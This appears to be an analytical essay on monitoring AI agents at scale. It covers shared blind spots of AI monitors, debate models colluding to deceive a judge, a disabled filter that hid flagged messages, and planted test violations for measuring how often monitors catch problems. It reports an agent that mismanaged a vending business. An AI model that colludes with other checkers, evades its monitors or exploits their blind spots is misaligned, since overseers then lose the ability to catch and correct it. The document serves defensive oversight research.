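Grouping cases by cause seems more promising, and market regulators already combine many alerts about one trader. If 9,000 violations come from five flaws in a widely used model, people could investigate five problems and correct every copy. The number of investigations would then depend on the number of distinct flaws rather than the number of agents running. This works only if there are few flaws and dealing with the harm can wait until people have investigated.

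Using AI to read records also costs money, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Routine monitoring surely costs much less per record than that investigation did, but the total still grows with the number of records.

### Shared blind spots

AI monitors may all miss the same thing. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that nine models failed to notice a kind of violation that a 20-line program could detect. More capable models did not do noticeably better, although nine models are too few to rule out a modest difference. Most of the problem disappeared when researchers told the models what to compare. A more capable monitor may therefore not fix a blind spot, but once people have found one, they can often fix it with little effort.

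An AI overseer may also work well in one setting and fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine and lost money. A later version, with improved models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

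The best reply to this objection is to combine checkers that fail for different reasons. Ordinary programs can enforce simple rules, such as spending limits, while AI monitors read what those programs can't interpret. Records from a bank or another company add a check that doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

### Collusion between checkers

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that two debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Kenton and colleagues discouraged this by making the two sides' rewards add up to one, so neither could gain unless the other lost. The same model played both roles, and its critiques still kept the judge accurate. This is encouraging evidence that copies of a model can check one another if training rewards them for it.

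The evidence covers mathematics problems and a critic that developers were actively training, whereas a monitor in daily use might get no reward for objecting. Hidden random review would help here too, since a colluding monitor and agent couldn't know which cases a person would later check.

### Who checks the monitor?

A disabled monitor raises no alerts, so it can look the same as a working monitor with nothing to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled Anthropic's safety filters on contractors' conversations for eleven months. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting also turned off the logs, so nobody could find the flagged messages without searching the raw transcripts. These filters check what people ask for rather than what agents do, but a monitor of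 agents could fail in the same way. The company's August 2026 report also disclosed an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read the contractors' messages. Reading them at one exchange a minute would have taken people about 1,200 years of full-time work. AI can therefore make up for a gap in monitoring if the original records survive and somebody notices the gap.

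People can measure a monitor's general accuracy with a small sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested this on a model that answered 80.5 percent of a set of exam questions correctly. When humans checked 200 answers, drawn from each of the model's confidence levels in proportion to the number of answers at that level, the estimate was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. Dividing the checks equally among the levels raised the error to 4.6 points, because many checks went to levels with few answers.

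Rare misses are much harder to measure, as in market surveillance. In the example with a million actions a day, reviewers would have to examine about 3 million actions, nearly everything the agents did in three days, to be fairly sure of finding one miss.

Planted violations avoid this problem. If staff plant 300 staged violations among the actions the monitor checks and it flags 285, its detection rate on such cases is about 95 percent, give or take 2.5 points, whether the agents take a million actions a day or a billion. An hourly test case would also quickly reveal that someone had switched the monitor off. But the measured rate applies only to the kinds of violation that staff thought to plant, so they have to keep adding new kinds, including any that caused trouble elsewhere.

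An outside regulator could also run such tests. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to oversee AI agents or to intervene when necessary. By planting violations, a small staff could test a monitor that runs all the time without reading the agents' work themselves. The regulator would need the legal power to insert test cases without warning the company, and someone inside the company would still have to stop the agents after a real alert.
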